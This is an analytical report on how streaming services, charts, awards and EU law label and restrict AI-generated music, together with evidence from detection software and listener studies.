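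Bandcamp, where artists sell music directly to fans, is stricter. In January 2026 it banned music that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part", along with any use of AI to impersonate other artists or styles. Ars Technica's headline, *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026), describes a narrower ban than the actual rule. Of the services' thresholds described here, "in substantial part" is the closest to the AI-Generated definition, but it may cover more, because a part can be substantial without being the main one. Bandcamp could therefore reject some recordings that IFPI and RIAA would call AI-Assisted.

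Reports differ on how Qobuz, a service that specialises in high-quality audio, treats fully AI-generated music. Stereogum wrote in August that Qobuz bans it, whereas Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, wrote in November that Qobuz labels it and keeps it out of recommendations. The later account matches Qobuz's February announcement that it would tag AI tracks and remove those that impersonated artists or manipulated streams. Giella also reported that YouTube requires uploaders to disclose AI, and that Amazon Music has systems against AI spam and impersonation but no other explicit policy on AI music.

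### One recording under eight schemes

Suppose a human band plays every instrument on a song, a model synthesises the lead vocal from typed words, and a chatbot writes the lyrics. The table shows how each service would treat the recording if the supplier declared all of this honestly and the service followed its published wording. The results are interpretations of that wording, not decisions by the services.

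| Scheme | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IFPI-RIAA labels | AI-Generated | The lead vocal is enough, and the lyrics don't count |
| Spotify song credits | A credit for AI vocals | The credits identify parts of the recording |
| Spotify AI Persona | No badge if the profile shows the real band | The badge depends on the artist's visual identity |
| Apple Music | Track and Composition tags | A lead vocal is a material portion, and AI wrote the lyrics |
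| Deezer | No tag | The recording is not fully AI-generated |
| Tidal | Allowed, with no tag | The recording is not wholly AI-generated |
| Beatport | Allowed, with the AI-assisted tag | The recording is not fully AI-generated |
| Bandcamp | Probably banned | A lead vocal is arguably a substantial part |

AI-Generated is the stronger of the two July labels, and Bandcamp would probably refuse the recording, but Deezer and Tidal subscribers would see no label. Beatport's customers would see a tag similar in name to AI-Assisted, the weaker July label. Each service would be applying its own rules correctly.

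If a human sang the vocal instead of AI, most of the rows would change. The recording would lose the July label, Spotify's vocal credit, Apple's Track tag and Beatport's tag, and Bandcamp would have little reason to object to it. Only Apple's Composition tag would remain, because a chatbot wrote the lyrics.

### Responses to the July labels

The Digital Media Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple Music, Pandora, Qobuz, Spotify, Tidal and YouTube, responded to the announcement the same day but did not commit any of them to adopting the labels. Its chief executive, Graham Davies, looked forward to "more detailed and accurate AI metadata" (DIMA, 2026).

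The word "detailed" may matter, because a single label for a whole track is less detailed than the DDEX disclosures that Spotify was already testing or the four tags that Apple had introduced. The services seem to have been asking suppliers for better information while keeping control over what listeners see.

Deezer, which is not on the association's list of members, offered its support. Hypebot reported that Suno wants to share decisions about how disclosures look. That would leave Suno with less of the responsibility, although its software made most of the AI tracks that Tidal found.

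No major streaming service appears to have adopted the two labels by early December 2026. Those that acted after July mostly introduced their own measures, such as Spotify's persona badge, Apple's "Made With AI" label and Tidal's ban. Beatport's tag uses the idea of AI assistance, but there is no sign that Beatport took its definition from IFPI and RIAA. The clearest adoption so far is by a chart.

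### Jacub and the Swedish chart

Charts had begun to exclude AI music before the labels existed. In January 2026 "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), by an act called Jacub, reached the top of Spotify's ranking in Sweden. The official chart, Sverigetopplistan, left it out. Ludvig Werner, head of IFPI's Swedish branch, explained that mainly AI-generated songs could not appear there.

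The people behind Jacub said AI had generated the voice and parts of the music, and described AI as a tool in a creative process that people controlled. On that account, the recording would be AI-Generated under the July definition because AI generated the lead vocal. The same account could have supported an argument that the recording was not "mainly" AI-generated, if people wrote the song and shaped most of the production.

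Sweden's threshold therefore resembles "the primary portion" but does not quite match the full definition, because "mainly" requires judging the whole recording, while under the July examples one important part can determine the label.

### The record companies' chart principles

On 29 July the three major record companies called for chart rules that would exclude recordings that aren't "substantially human made". Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and several independent labels joined them. The phrase echoes the AI-Assisted definition, but the companies' principles don't define it. Complete Music Update read the basic rule as allowing AI-assisted tracks to chart and excluding entirely AI-generated ones. That reading doesn't cover a recording by a human band with an AI singer, which is neither entirely AI-generated nor, under the July definitions, AI-Assisted.

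An AI-Assisted recording can also fail the principles for reasons unrelated to how much AI it contains. Any generative AI service used to make it must be "properly authorised and lawful", and releasing the recording must not break that service's terms. Music taken out of a "walled garden", a platform that lets users share their AI tracks only within it, would fail the second condition.

An otherwise human recording with an added AI harmony is AI-Assisted whether or not the generator used was licensed, but it could enter a chart that follows the principles only if the generator was licensed. Neither July label identifies the software, so a chart compiler would have to ask which generator was used. Complete Music Update pointed out that only a small minority of AI music platforms are fully licensed, and that the industry would need a clear guide to which ones are.

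IFPI applied the principles directly to several charts, including those of Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. It listed 24 more that it hoped would follow, including those of Sweden, Germany, France, Italy, South Korea and Australia. The main US and UK charts were not on either list.

AI-generated music was still eligible for the US Billboard charts in late August, according to Bandwagon's *Australia bans AI-generated songs from its official music charts*. Billboard had chosen to label AI music instead of excluding it, using labels from the music data company Luminate. The same recording could therefore chart in the United States but be ineligible in Brazil.

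### ARIA's decision

ARIA went further than IFPI by adopting the July definitions themselves, so its threshold matches AI-Generated almost word for word. The rule in its charts code is slightly broader than the label. It excludes recordings that are not "substantially human created", including those in which AI made the primary portion, and the word "including" allows ARIA to exclude others. The code also bars recordings that fail to comply with "any industry or legally required AI labelling standards". ARIA could use that clause against an AI-Assisted recording released without its label, although a supplier might reply that a voluntary standard doesn't require anything.

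ARIA did not adopt IFPI's test for authorised AI services. Music Business Worldwide wrote that ARIA had left it out for now because licensing was still developing rapidly, although Fortune reported that eligible music must come from legal AI services. The singer who used an unlicensed generator for a harmony might therefore still chart in Australia, provided the recording complies with copyright and other laws.

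When ARIA excludes a recording, it may remove it from past charts as well as future ones, withdraw its Gold or Platinum accreditation and ask for a number-one award back. The recording also becomes ineligible for the ARIA Awards. A supplier who is unsure about a rule can ask for a ruling in writing, and artists can contest an exclusion with evidence of how they made the recording. Disputes can go to ARIA's chart committee and then to its board.

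### The Australian "Like a Prayer"

The decision followed weeks of argument about a cover of "Like a Prayer" by Josh Fawaz, a producer from Queensland. In July, before Fawaz had confirmed any use of AI, musicians and producers were asking whether a person had sung it. According to Smithsonian magazine, experts regarded its "highly compressed" sound as a giveaway of AI use. The track had more than 35 million Spotify streams at that point and passed 48 million by late August.

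Fawaz then confirmed that he had used AI and updated the track's Spotify description to say that the vocals and drums were AI-generated, according to Information Age. The cover had reached fourth place on two ARIA charts in July and later topped the dance singles chart. In the week of 24 August, it was 14 places above a new song by Madonna and Kylie Minogue on the chart of Australian dance singles.

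The cover is probably AI-Generated and so fails ARIA's rule, unless Fawaz converted a human vocal and the AI drums are too minor to count. The cover would fare better under the other schemes. Spotify's credits identify the AI parts, but there is no obvious reason for an AI Persona badge because Fawaz is a real person. Tidal's ban would not apply if people made the rest of the music. ARIA has no power over streaming services, and Barnett (2026) observed in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist* that the services could keep profiting from tracks that the charts exclude.

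Catherine Strong, a sociologist of popular music at RMIT University, told Information Age that chart eligibility doesn't affect a recording's right to royalties. She doubted that exclusion alone would discourage people from making such tracks if radio stations and other outlets kept playing them. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, had asked radio stations to adopt similar rules.

### Awards

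The Grammys have a much lower threshold for human involvement. In June 2023 the Recording Academy ruled that only human creators could win or be nominated, and that a work with no human authorship was ineligible in every category. According to *‘Only Human Creators’* (Teng, 2023), the human contribution has to be "meaningful" and relevant to the category the work enters. A contribution can be meaningful without being the primary one, although TheWrap's *Grammy Awards Restrict Eligibility for Music Containing AI Content* summarised the rule as requiring a human to be the "primary creator".

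An AI-Generated recording can therefore be eligible for a Grammy. The human band with the AI singer might qualify in a category that recognises its playing or arranging, but it would have a weak case in a solo vocal category. This is consistent with the Academy's signing of the July announcement, because the Academy can reward people's contributions to a recording and still want listeners to know that AI sang on it.

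The ARIA Awards are stricter. Under entry criteria that ARIA introduced in June 2026, before the labels, AI "cannot be the sole or central element" of a recording. A lead vocal is central to most pop songs, so this rule probably excludes most recordings that are AI-Generated under the July definition. The criteria also require any AI used to come from an authorised service, a requirement that ARIA left out of its charts code. An Australian singer who used an unlicensed generator for backing vocals could therefore have a number-one single that was ineligible for an ARIA Award.

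## Who declares AI use, who checks it and what the law requires

The choice between AI-Generated and AI-Assisted depends on details of how a recording was made, such as who sang the lead, whether a person played the bass line, and whether a model copied a phrase or made it up. Usually only the people who were there know these details. An outsider would struggle to tell from the finished version of "I Run", for example, whether Harrison Walker had sung the part first. The sponsors therefore based the labels on self-declaration, a statement by whoever supplies the recording.

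The person who fills in the form may not know whether AI was used. Metro Boomin did not know that the track he sampled came from a music generator, and a distributor with thousands of uploads knows only what the uploaders tell it. Spotify's song credits have the same weakness, and Spotify admitted in April that the feature "isn't a complete solution on its own", according to MyJoyOnline.

Makers could support a declaration with the raw vocal take, dated project files or their account history with an AI generator, but IFPI and RIAA don't ask suppliers to keep any of these in the July release.

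### Reasons to disclose and reasons to stay silent

Self-declaration works best when suppliers lose little by answering honestly, but they had more to lose as 2026 went on. The clearest example is Tidal's ban on wholly AI-generated recordings, which starts on 9 December. A supplier who declares such a recording is certain to have it rejected, but can get it accepted by saying nothing if Tidal's software doesn't detect it.

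Deezer excludes fully AI-generated music from recommendations and editorial playlists, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. Since October, users have also been able to remove such music from their catalogue entirely, as McKerrell (2026) reported in *Deezer will now let users fully exclude AI-generated music*. Suppliers can usually avoid such restrictions by not declaring AI use on a service that relies on declarations, but Deezer relies on detection software, so they gain nothing by this if the software works.

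In Deezer's November survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 69% believed that fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods, Wendel reported. The headline of Tate (2026), *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*, used the word "slop" for the music that the record companies wanted kept off the charts. A musician who used a generator for one string part may not want to be associated with that word.

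Apple and some charts now require a declaration of AI use, and a producer who hides it risks embarrassment if it comes out later. These reasons to disclose matter little to anonymous bulk uploaders. The chart rules also encourage only partial disclosure, because an Australian artist who declares a recording AI-Generated gives up its place in the charts.

A supplier with a borderline recording therefore has a good reason to choose "AI-Assisted" over "AI-Generated", and the wording of the two definitions often leaves room to do so. Every penalty that a service or chart attaches to "AI-Generated" strengthens that incentive. Penalties may be justified for other reasons, such as protecting royalties, but they make a label less reliable when it depends on the supplier's honesty.

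The record companies have not always favoured a voluntary approach. In March, according to Music Business Worldwide, Sony Music's Dennis Kooker said at the launch of IFPI's annual report that "transparency shouldn't be optional". The scheme IFPI announced four months later is voluntary, but Kooker was addressing the streaming services, over which IFPI has no authority.

The argument over who should label AI music is partly about power, because whoever assigns the label can influence recommendations and payments. Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?* described the argument as a "proxy war for control, value" and the definition of music on commercial platforms. Robert Prey, who studies streaming at the Oxford Internet Institute, told MyJoyOnline that Spotify faces a "borderline existential" balancing act because it wants to avoid judging how people make music but risks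 losing listeners' trust.

Some undeclared AI music has a large and genuine audience, and better fraud controls would not label it. PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?* therefore goes too far when it cites Deezer's figures on fraudulent streams to argue that the transparency and fraud problems are in practice the same.

### The leaked record-company study

On 7 December 2026 the Guardian reported on a leaked study in which one of the world's largest record companies examined AI labelling on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) reports that all five carried AI-generated tracks with millions of plays and no AI label. A fully AI-generated release could be labelled on one service but not on another. The examples included releases by two well-known AI acts, Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. The study rated Deezer the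 most consistent of the five.

The study tested the labels that the services already had, not AI-Generated and AI-Assisted.

Enlly Blue is a fictitious singer with six albums. The single "Through My Soul" had passed 11 million views on YouTube by June, according to ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026). If AI made the whole recording, as ArtistDirect's account suggests, it would be AI-Generated on any reading of the July text. The services would then have failed to label a clear case, and doubt about the meaning of "key" or "primary" would not explain the missing labels.

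The composer Adrian Younge found the track "constructed rather than performed" and recorded a live version with his Midnight Hour ensemble and the singer Loren Oden. That version would need no label under the July 2026 system.

The services' replies to the Guardian show that they see their responsibilities differently. YouTube updated the tracks that the newspaper had flagged. Deezer said that its software can miss synthetic tracks if uploaders have tampered with the audio, and that a future update would probably catch these ones. Apple left the declaration to the suppliers, saying that it was notifying the record companies and distributors concerned so that they could review the tracks and add the tags themselves.

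Spotify replied that it doesn't promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists, and that it labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans. Houghton noted that the flagged acts were presenting themselves as human musicians and still had no label when the article came out. Tidal did not comment. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's account of the *Guardian* story differs on Apple. It says that neither Apple nor Tidal had said whether it would label AI content. Apple may have answered about the flagged tracks without making a wider promise.

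The Guardian obtained the study from unnamed sources and did not identify the company behind it, which must be Universal, Sony or Warner. All three compete with AI music for listeners and royalties, and had called for AI-generated recordings to be kept off the charts. Neither Houghton nor Anadolu Ajansı reports how many tracks the study covered, what share lacked labels, how the company chose them or how it established that AI had made them. If its staff searched specifically for popular AI acts without labels, their findings would not show how common missing labels are. The study is good evidence that labelling is inconsistent, especially since YouTube then corrected its labels, but it can't support an estimate of how much AI music goes unlabelled.

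Music Business Worldwide described a smaller example, an act called Sunlashed whose music was playing in a British clothes shop. Deezer had tagged it as AI-generated, while Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music showed no label. This is only one act, but the writer came across it by chance rather than by looking for labelling failures.

Responding to the leak, Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told the Guardian that the platforms were taking a "very permissive" approach and relied too heavily on uploaders to disclose AI use. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, who used to run the trade body UK Music, also responding, rejected the idea that AI music is too hard to police, pointing to Deezer's handling of royalties and Tidal's coming ban. Both examples concern fully AI-generated music, the kind that software detects best.

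### What detection can establish

Detection software looks for traces that a music generator leaves in the audio. Developers typically train a model on many human and AI-generated recordings until it can tell them apart, often from patterns too faint to hear. Deezer's team spent two and a half years on its tool, according to Michigan Public.

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), three Deezer researchers reported that detection software reached 99.8% accuracy in tests on real audio and artificial reconstructions of it. They also warned that a good test score doesn't show how a detector will handle altered audio or generators it was not trained on. *SONICS*, another 2025 project, assembled more than 97,000 songs for training and testing detectors, about half of them made with generators such as Suno and Udio. Both projects focused on distinguishing wholly artificial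 audio from real recordings. This is close to what Deezer and Tidal try to determine, but it is only part of what the July labels require.

A positive result is more reliable than a negative one. If the software finds strong traces of a known generator throughout a track, there is good reason to think AI made it. If it finds nothing, the track may be human-made, or it may come from a generator the software doesn't recognise. Deezer's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that their tool could detect songs only from certain generators. Changes to the audio can also make detection less accurate.

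Played by Humans, a tool from the ad agency TBWA\Chiat\Day LA, scans tracks for traces of AI and gives a stamp to those in which it finds none. ArtistDirect reported that the tool had examined more than 1.6 million tracks by June. Unlike the July labels, the stamp marks human-made music, but an AI-generated track could also receive it if the tool fails to recognise the generator used.

False positives, in which software flags a human recording as AI, are rarer but do more harm to the person affected. A service that receives 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human ones a day, roughly Deezer's figures in October, and wrongly flags one human track in a thousand would mislabel 90 human recordings a day, or nearly 33,000 a year. If it also caught every AI track, 99.9% of its flags would still be correct.

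Much less of the music that people actually play is AI-generated, so a larger share of a detector's flags on it will be wrong. If 20 of 1,000 such tracks are AI-generated, software that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the human ones would flag about 30 tracks, about a third of them wrongly. A detector that is good enough to screen bulk uploads may therefore be too unreliable for a popular artist's new single, so a service that relies on a detector needs an appeals process.

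Telling the two July labels apart is even harder. To label a mixed recording, software would have to find the AI-made parts among the human ones, identify each part and classify it as the lead vocal, a key instrumental performance or something minor. The first step is a technical problem that better tools may solve, but the last requires judgement even from people who know exactly who played what.

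Voice conversion is probably the hardest case to check, because software may detect only generated sound whether or not a person sang the part first. For "Where That Came From", the best evidence that a person sang would be James Dupré's original recording, which a streaming service doesn't have.

Human recordings processed with AI tools face the opposite risk. A repaired or remastered track might contain traces of an AI model even though every performance on it is human. If a detector reported only "AI present", that could lead to a label the track doesn't need under the July definitions.

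Detection is therefore most useful as a check on suppliers who declare nothing. If software finds that a track is fully generated and the supplier has left the AI field blank or chosen AI-Assisted, the service can question the supplier. The service can't do much about a supplier who wrongly declares AI-Assisted for a human band with an AI singer, because the software may well find, correctly, that the recording is part human and part AI.

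### The EU's disclosure rules

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, has imposed disclosure duties since 2 August 2026. Two of the duties in Article 50 matter for music, and they apply to different people.

Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, must mark generated audio so that software can recognise it. This rule applies to companies such as Suno and potentially to voice-cloning tools, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Fines for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

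Deployers are people or companies that use an AI system professionally, such as a producer who makes a vocal with Suno and sells the track. They must disclose deep fakes. The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published on 20 July treat regular economic benefit as a sign of professional use, so an unknown musician who earns steady royalties could be a deployer, while someone who makes AI songs for fun is not. Producers outside the EU have the same duty if they foresee that people in the EU will hear the result.

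The Act uses "deep fake" more broadly than everyday speech does, to cover AI-generated or manipulated audio that resembles existing people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and counts realistic AI personas and voices among "persons". A recording by an invented singer such as Enlly Blue could therefore be a deep fake even if the voice doesn't resemble any particular person's, as long as listeners would take the performance for a human one.

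The Act has a lighter rule for evidently artistic or creative works. The Commission includes music among these and gives AI-generated music that resembles the style of existing artists as an example. Deployers must still disclose the deep fake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The ordinary rule for audio can require a spoken disclaimer at the start, which would interrupt an album before every song.

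The table compares this duty with the July labels. Both columns are interpretations, and the EU results could change depending on how a supplier presents a track.

| Recording | July label | Must the deployer disclose a deep fake? |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt-made track by an invented singer who seems real | AI-Generated | Probably, under the lighter rule |
| A human vocal converted into a famous singer's voice, with permission | Probably AI-Assisted | Probably, under the lighter rule |
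| A fully generated electronic instrumental, openly credited to software | AI-Generated | Probably not |
| A human singer and band, with AI strings in one chorus | AI-Assisted | Probably not |
| A chatbot's lyrics, sung and played by people | None | No |

The results differ because the labels depend on how much AI contributed, while the EU deep-fake rule depends on whether the audio could mislead someone. An openly artificial instrumental may not mislead anyone. The converted vocal gets the milder label, "AI-Assisted", but it is much like the audio the EU rule is mainly meant to cover.

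The two systems agree on minor technical work. The Commission doesn't consider noise reduction or volume changes to create a deep fake if they leave the substance unchanged, and neither would receive a July label. The EU's separate rule on AI-written text covers only text published to inform people about matters of public interest, so it excludes almost all song lyrics.

### The EU's own icons

A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. The EU published it on 10 June 2026, and the Commission and a board of member states' representatives found it adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to Reed Smith. IFPI and RIAA announced their labels the next day.

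Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) includes three icons. The first combines "AI" with "generated" and is for fully AI-generated content. The second combines "AI" with "modified" and is for content that AI has partly changed. The third is a basic icon that lets the user add an explanation. The law firm Philip Lee says the first icon is for content with no human-created elements apart from the prompt, and gives "fully AI-composed music" as an example.

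The EU's category for fully generated content is therefore much narrower than the AI-Generated label. A recording by a human band with an AI singer gets the AI-Generated label but doesn't fit the EU's icon for fully generated content. Xania Monet's recordings might not fit the icon either, if Telisha Jones's lyrics count as a human-created element. In Europe, "AI generated" could soon have different meanings on videos and songs.

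The EU also tested its designs on people in several member states. Icons with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer than those without. The icons suggested by the sponsors of the July system include no such word.

Companies that sign the code agree to use its icons or an equivalent whose main element is "AI" in capital letters, unless national language laws prevent it. The black tile appears to meet that requirement, but the white tile, with its lower-case "ai", does not. A record company that had signed the code could not rely on the white tile as drawn for a converted vocal that counted as a deep fake. The sponsors could fix this by capitalizing the letters, though they would then need another way to tell the labels apart.

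### Could the July labels help companies comply?

The sponsors said that their labels would support compliance with disclosure rules in different jurisdictions. The labels do almost nothing to help meet the EU's marking duty, which falls on the developer of the software, not on the supplier of a track. The code also requires signatories to put a watermark in the audio and signed metadata in the file, and a declaration in a distributor's form provides neither.

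Watermarks may also help producers choose a label. Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks, generally free of charge, so a producer could check a generated stem if it still carries its watermark. Such a tool might have kept Metro Boomin from unknowingly sampling an AI recording. It would show that AI made the stem, but not whether the part was important enough to make the finished recording AI-Generated.

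A July label could partly fulfil the deep-fake duty. The code allows an icon next to the audio in an app, provided listeners can see it without special action and no later than when they first encounter the track. A black tile beside the title could meet that test, but a disclosure that listeners find only by opening the song credits probably could not.

But the deployer usually doesn't control the app. A streaming service that only distributes other people's recordings is not a deployer, and the Commission encourages such services to preserve labels but does not require it under Article 50. A producer could therefore declare AI use correctly and still see the track appear with no icon. The Commission suggests that deployers address this in their contracts with distribution partners. The sponsors' claim has the most merit here, because a shared set of labels would make such contracts easier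 to write.

The label also has to come from the right party. A record company that buys a finished track and had no say over the use of AI may not be the deployer of the AI, even though it may fill in the July declaration. A correct label doesn't make an unauthorised voice clone lawful, because the EU's disclosure rules don't affect personality rights or copyright.

A company that applied the July labels perfectly would thus disclose AI use in some recordings where EU law doesn't require it, which does no legal harm. But relying on the label alone is risky, because the supplier would still have to consider whether listeners could mistake the audio for a real performance and make sure they saw the disclosure.

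In the United States, Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced an AI Labeling Act in 2023 that would have required developers of generative AI to include a clear disclosure in its output. It did not become law, and a bill with the same title followed in 2026. A law modeled on the 2023 bill would place the main duty on developers such as Suno, and a record company's choice between the "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" icons would not fulfill that duty.

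## How listeners read AI labels

Vikki Oakley and Mitch Glazier, the heads of IFPI and RIAA, called the labels "immediately understandable". Neither body appears to have published a test in which listeners saw the two icons and explained what they meant. The closest evidence comes from surveys about AI music and experiments in which people heard music presented with other labels. Nearly all of it concerns music made entirely with AI, so it is more useful for judging the AI-Generated label than the AI-Assisted one.

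### The Deezer/Ipsos survey

Music Business Worldwide's report on the July labels cited a survey of 9,000 people in which 97% could not tell AI songs from human-made ones and 80% wanted fully AI tracks clearly labelled. The research firm Ipsos ran the survey online for Deezer from 6 to 10 October 2025, with adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Participants heard three tracks and judged which, if any, were fully AI-generated. All three were rock samples, two AI-generated and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

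O'Brien explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that the 97% includes everyone who misjudged even one of the three tracks. The figure is easy to misread. Sayers (2026), for example, wrote in *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* that only 3% of listeners could tell the difference, which overlooks the people who got two out of three.

Someone guessing at random would get all three tracks right 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of participants did, so they were not just guessing, and the choice of tracks probably misled many of them in the same way. O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people. One got all three right, and 43% of the individual answers were correct. Several said one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and called it human.

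A larger and more informative test, reported by Scientific American, drew on thousands of songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit. Participants heard pairs of songs and picked out the AI-generated one 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. Musical training may not help much. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) tested 71 musically trained listeners on melodies by people, by AI and by both together, and found only a very small link between a melody's real origin and the listeners' guesses. Most people therefore have to trust a label and are unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

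The 80% figure covers a narrower range of music than the July system does. According to Wendel, the statement people agreed with was about "100% AI-generated music", and the questions about skipping, filtering and recommendations also concerned only such music. The survey therefore doesn't show demand for an AI-Assisted label, and it doesn't fully support the AI-Generated label, which covers more than fully AI-generated music.

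Wanting a label also doesn't always mean wanting to avoid the music. Of the 6,791 participants who used streaming services, 45% wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music and 40% said they would skip it, but 66% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

The best evidence about partly AI-made music comes from a much smaller study, one of 18 reviewed in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026). The study's 57 participants heard human, co-created and fully AI-generated tracks. They generally supported disclosure and found the co-created tracks particularly hard to identify. These findings are a reason to want an AI-Assisted label, but such a small convenience sample can't show how many listeners want one.

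### The same music with and without an AI label

Youbeat's article on the July announcement, *The Music Industry Just Proposed a Standard for Labeling AI Tracks* (2026), mentioned a finding that people engage less deeply with music labelled as AI, even when a person made it. The finding comes from *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (2026), in which Wu and Holmes studied whether listeners imagine a story while they hear instrumental music.

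In the first study, 99 Americans heard six classical pieces, all by human composers, and guessed whether a person or a computer had composed each one. They were more likely to imagine a story for pieces they thought a person had composed. Suspecting AI may make listeners less likely to imagine a story, or imagining a story may make them more likely to think a person composed the piece.

The second study separated these explanations. Three hundred people heard eight piano clips, four by human composers and four that AI software had modelled on them. During each clip, the screen showed a randomly assigned label, "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", so half of the labels were false. People imagined a story for 57% of the clips with the human label and 50% of those with the AI label. Their engagement with the story averaged 3.42 and 3.23 respectively on a six-point scale, a gap of about a sixth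 of a standard deviation. The clip's actual composer made no significant difference.

These effects are real but small, and a headline such as Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* omits their size. The experiment also tested a label for composers, but the July system does not cover composition.

An experiment described by He and Sun comes closer to the July labels because it concerned the performer. Its 120 participants watched classical piano performances with identical audio, presented as played by either a human pianist or an autonomous AI piano. They rated the supposed AI performances lower for liking, quality and engagement.

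Results for popular music are less consistent. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes two experiments from 2024. In the first, which used electronic dance music, disclosing that AI had made a song did not lower its ratings. In the second, which also included pop, listeners liked the AI-generated songs better than the human ones, but when told that AI had made a song, they were less interested in hearing it again and would pay less for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of this drop. The article does not give the size of either effect.

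By contrast, an experiment in Singapore found no negative bias against pop songs labeled as AI. *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 64 students heard 30-second excerpts from eight Suno songs, half of them presented as human-composed. The students reported more positive emotions for the songs labeled as AI, but otherwise rated the two sets of songs much the same. All the songs were "happy and chill" by design, so the result may not extend to music that people value for its sincerity.

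Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played AI-generated instrumentals to 178 people in three groups. Average liking on a five-point scale was 2.88 in the group that believed AI had composed the music, 3.18 in the group that believed it came from film soundtracks, and 2.87 in the group that expected a mixture of human and AI music. The gap between the first two groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI. Those attitudes predicted liking in all three groups.

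According to He and Sun, an AI label affects considered judgements, such as liking and quality, more consistently than immediate emotional responses. A black AI-Generated tile would probably make some listeners think slightly less of a track. The studies don't support a stronger prediction, and their results differ on which genres the label would hurt most.

### "Generated" and "assisted"

*Openness to Experience and Composer Bias* (Ujčič, 2025), a bachelor's thesis in psychology, appears to be the only music experiment to have compared human-made, AI-assisted and fully AI-generated labels. Its 80 participants listened to the same 90-second pop song, generated by Suno. They read that a human artist had made it, that a human artist had made it with AI tools, or that AI had made all of it. They then rated how strongly they felt nine emotions, such as wonder and nostalgia, on a seven-point scale.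 The average rating was 2.94 for the human-made label, 2.38 for AI-assisted and 2.35 for fully AI-generated.

At face value, the AI-assisted description lowered ratings almost as much as the stronger one. However, the difference between the human and AI-assisted versions narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). The participants came mainly from the students' social circles and heard only one song. With fewer than 30 people in an average group, the experiment could easily have missed a half-point difference between the two AI descriptions. The result is a good reason to test the AI-Assisted label properly, but it doesn't establish that the label fails.

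The thesis also gives reason to doubt that the labels will be "immediately understandable". Of the 110 people who completed the survey, 27 could not correctly say afterwards whether the song was supposed to be by a human, by a human with AI or by AI alone, so Ujčič excluded them from the results. Some were probably careless, as people often are in online surveys. But all of them had read an explanation in words a few minutes earlier, whereas a listener scrolling through a playlist would see only two letters in a small tile.

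The evidence from outside music concerns labels on images and news. A study of image labels, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), summarises earlier work in which people correctly connected the terms "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content. People seem worse at judging how much AI was involved. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Altay and Gilardi, who linked readers' scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to their assumption that AI had done all the work.

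News readers mostly want to know whether a story is true, so they may treat a label differently than music fans do. The headlines also had no second, milder label for comparison. Listeners who have learned both July icons might well interpret them correctly, but "immediately" suggests that listeners would understand the icons without having to learn them first.

### Effects on unlabelled tracks

Many listeners assume that people made the music they hear. In the Deezer/Ipsos survey, 58% of streaming users believed their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them, and another 25% weren't sure. Deezer was then the only streaming service that tagged such music, so most of the 58% had not based their belief on labels.

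Labels could strengthen the assumption. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect" that psychologists have found in news. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that labels on AI-generated images similarly made people more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made images.

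No published experiment appears to have tested what listeners conclude from a missing label on music, by labelling some tracks in a playlist and asking who made the rest. The news and image studies show that people draw conclusions from a missing label, but they mostly measured whether people believed a claim. Songs usually don't contain claims, so these studies don't show how strongly listeners would draw conclusions about unlabelled tracks.

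Listeners may be most likely to mistake an undeclared AI track for human work when they enjoy it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 34 people preferred an AI-generated calm track to a human one without knowing which was which, and 32 of them thought a human had composed the AI track. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people also tend to credit unlabelled visual art they like to human artists.

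Labels could also have the opposite effect and make listeners suspicious of all music. In Stammer and colleagues' study, people who expected a mixture of human and AI music liked it no better than those who believed it was all AI. On a scale from 1 for "definitely AI" to 6 for "definitely human", their guesses averaged 3.26, slightly towards AI. The study did not test partial labelling, because none of its tracks had a label. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether listeners believe the labels catch most AI music.

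### Would the milder label protect artists?

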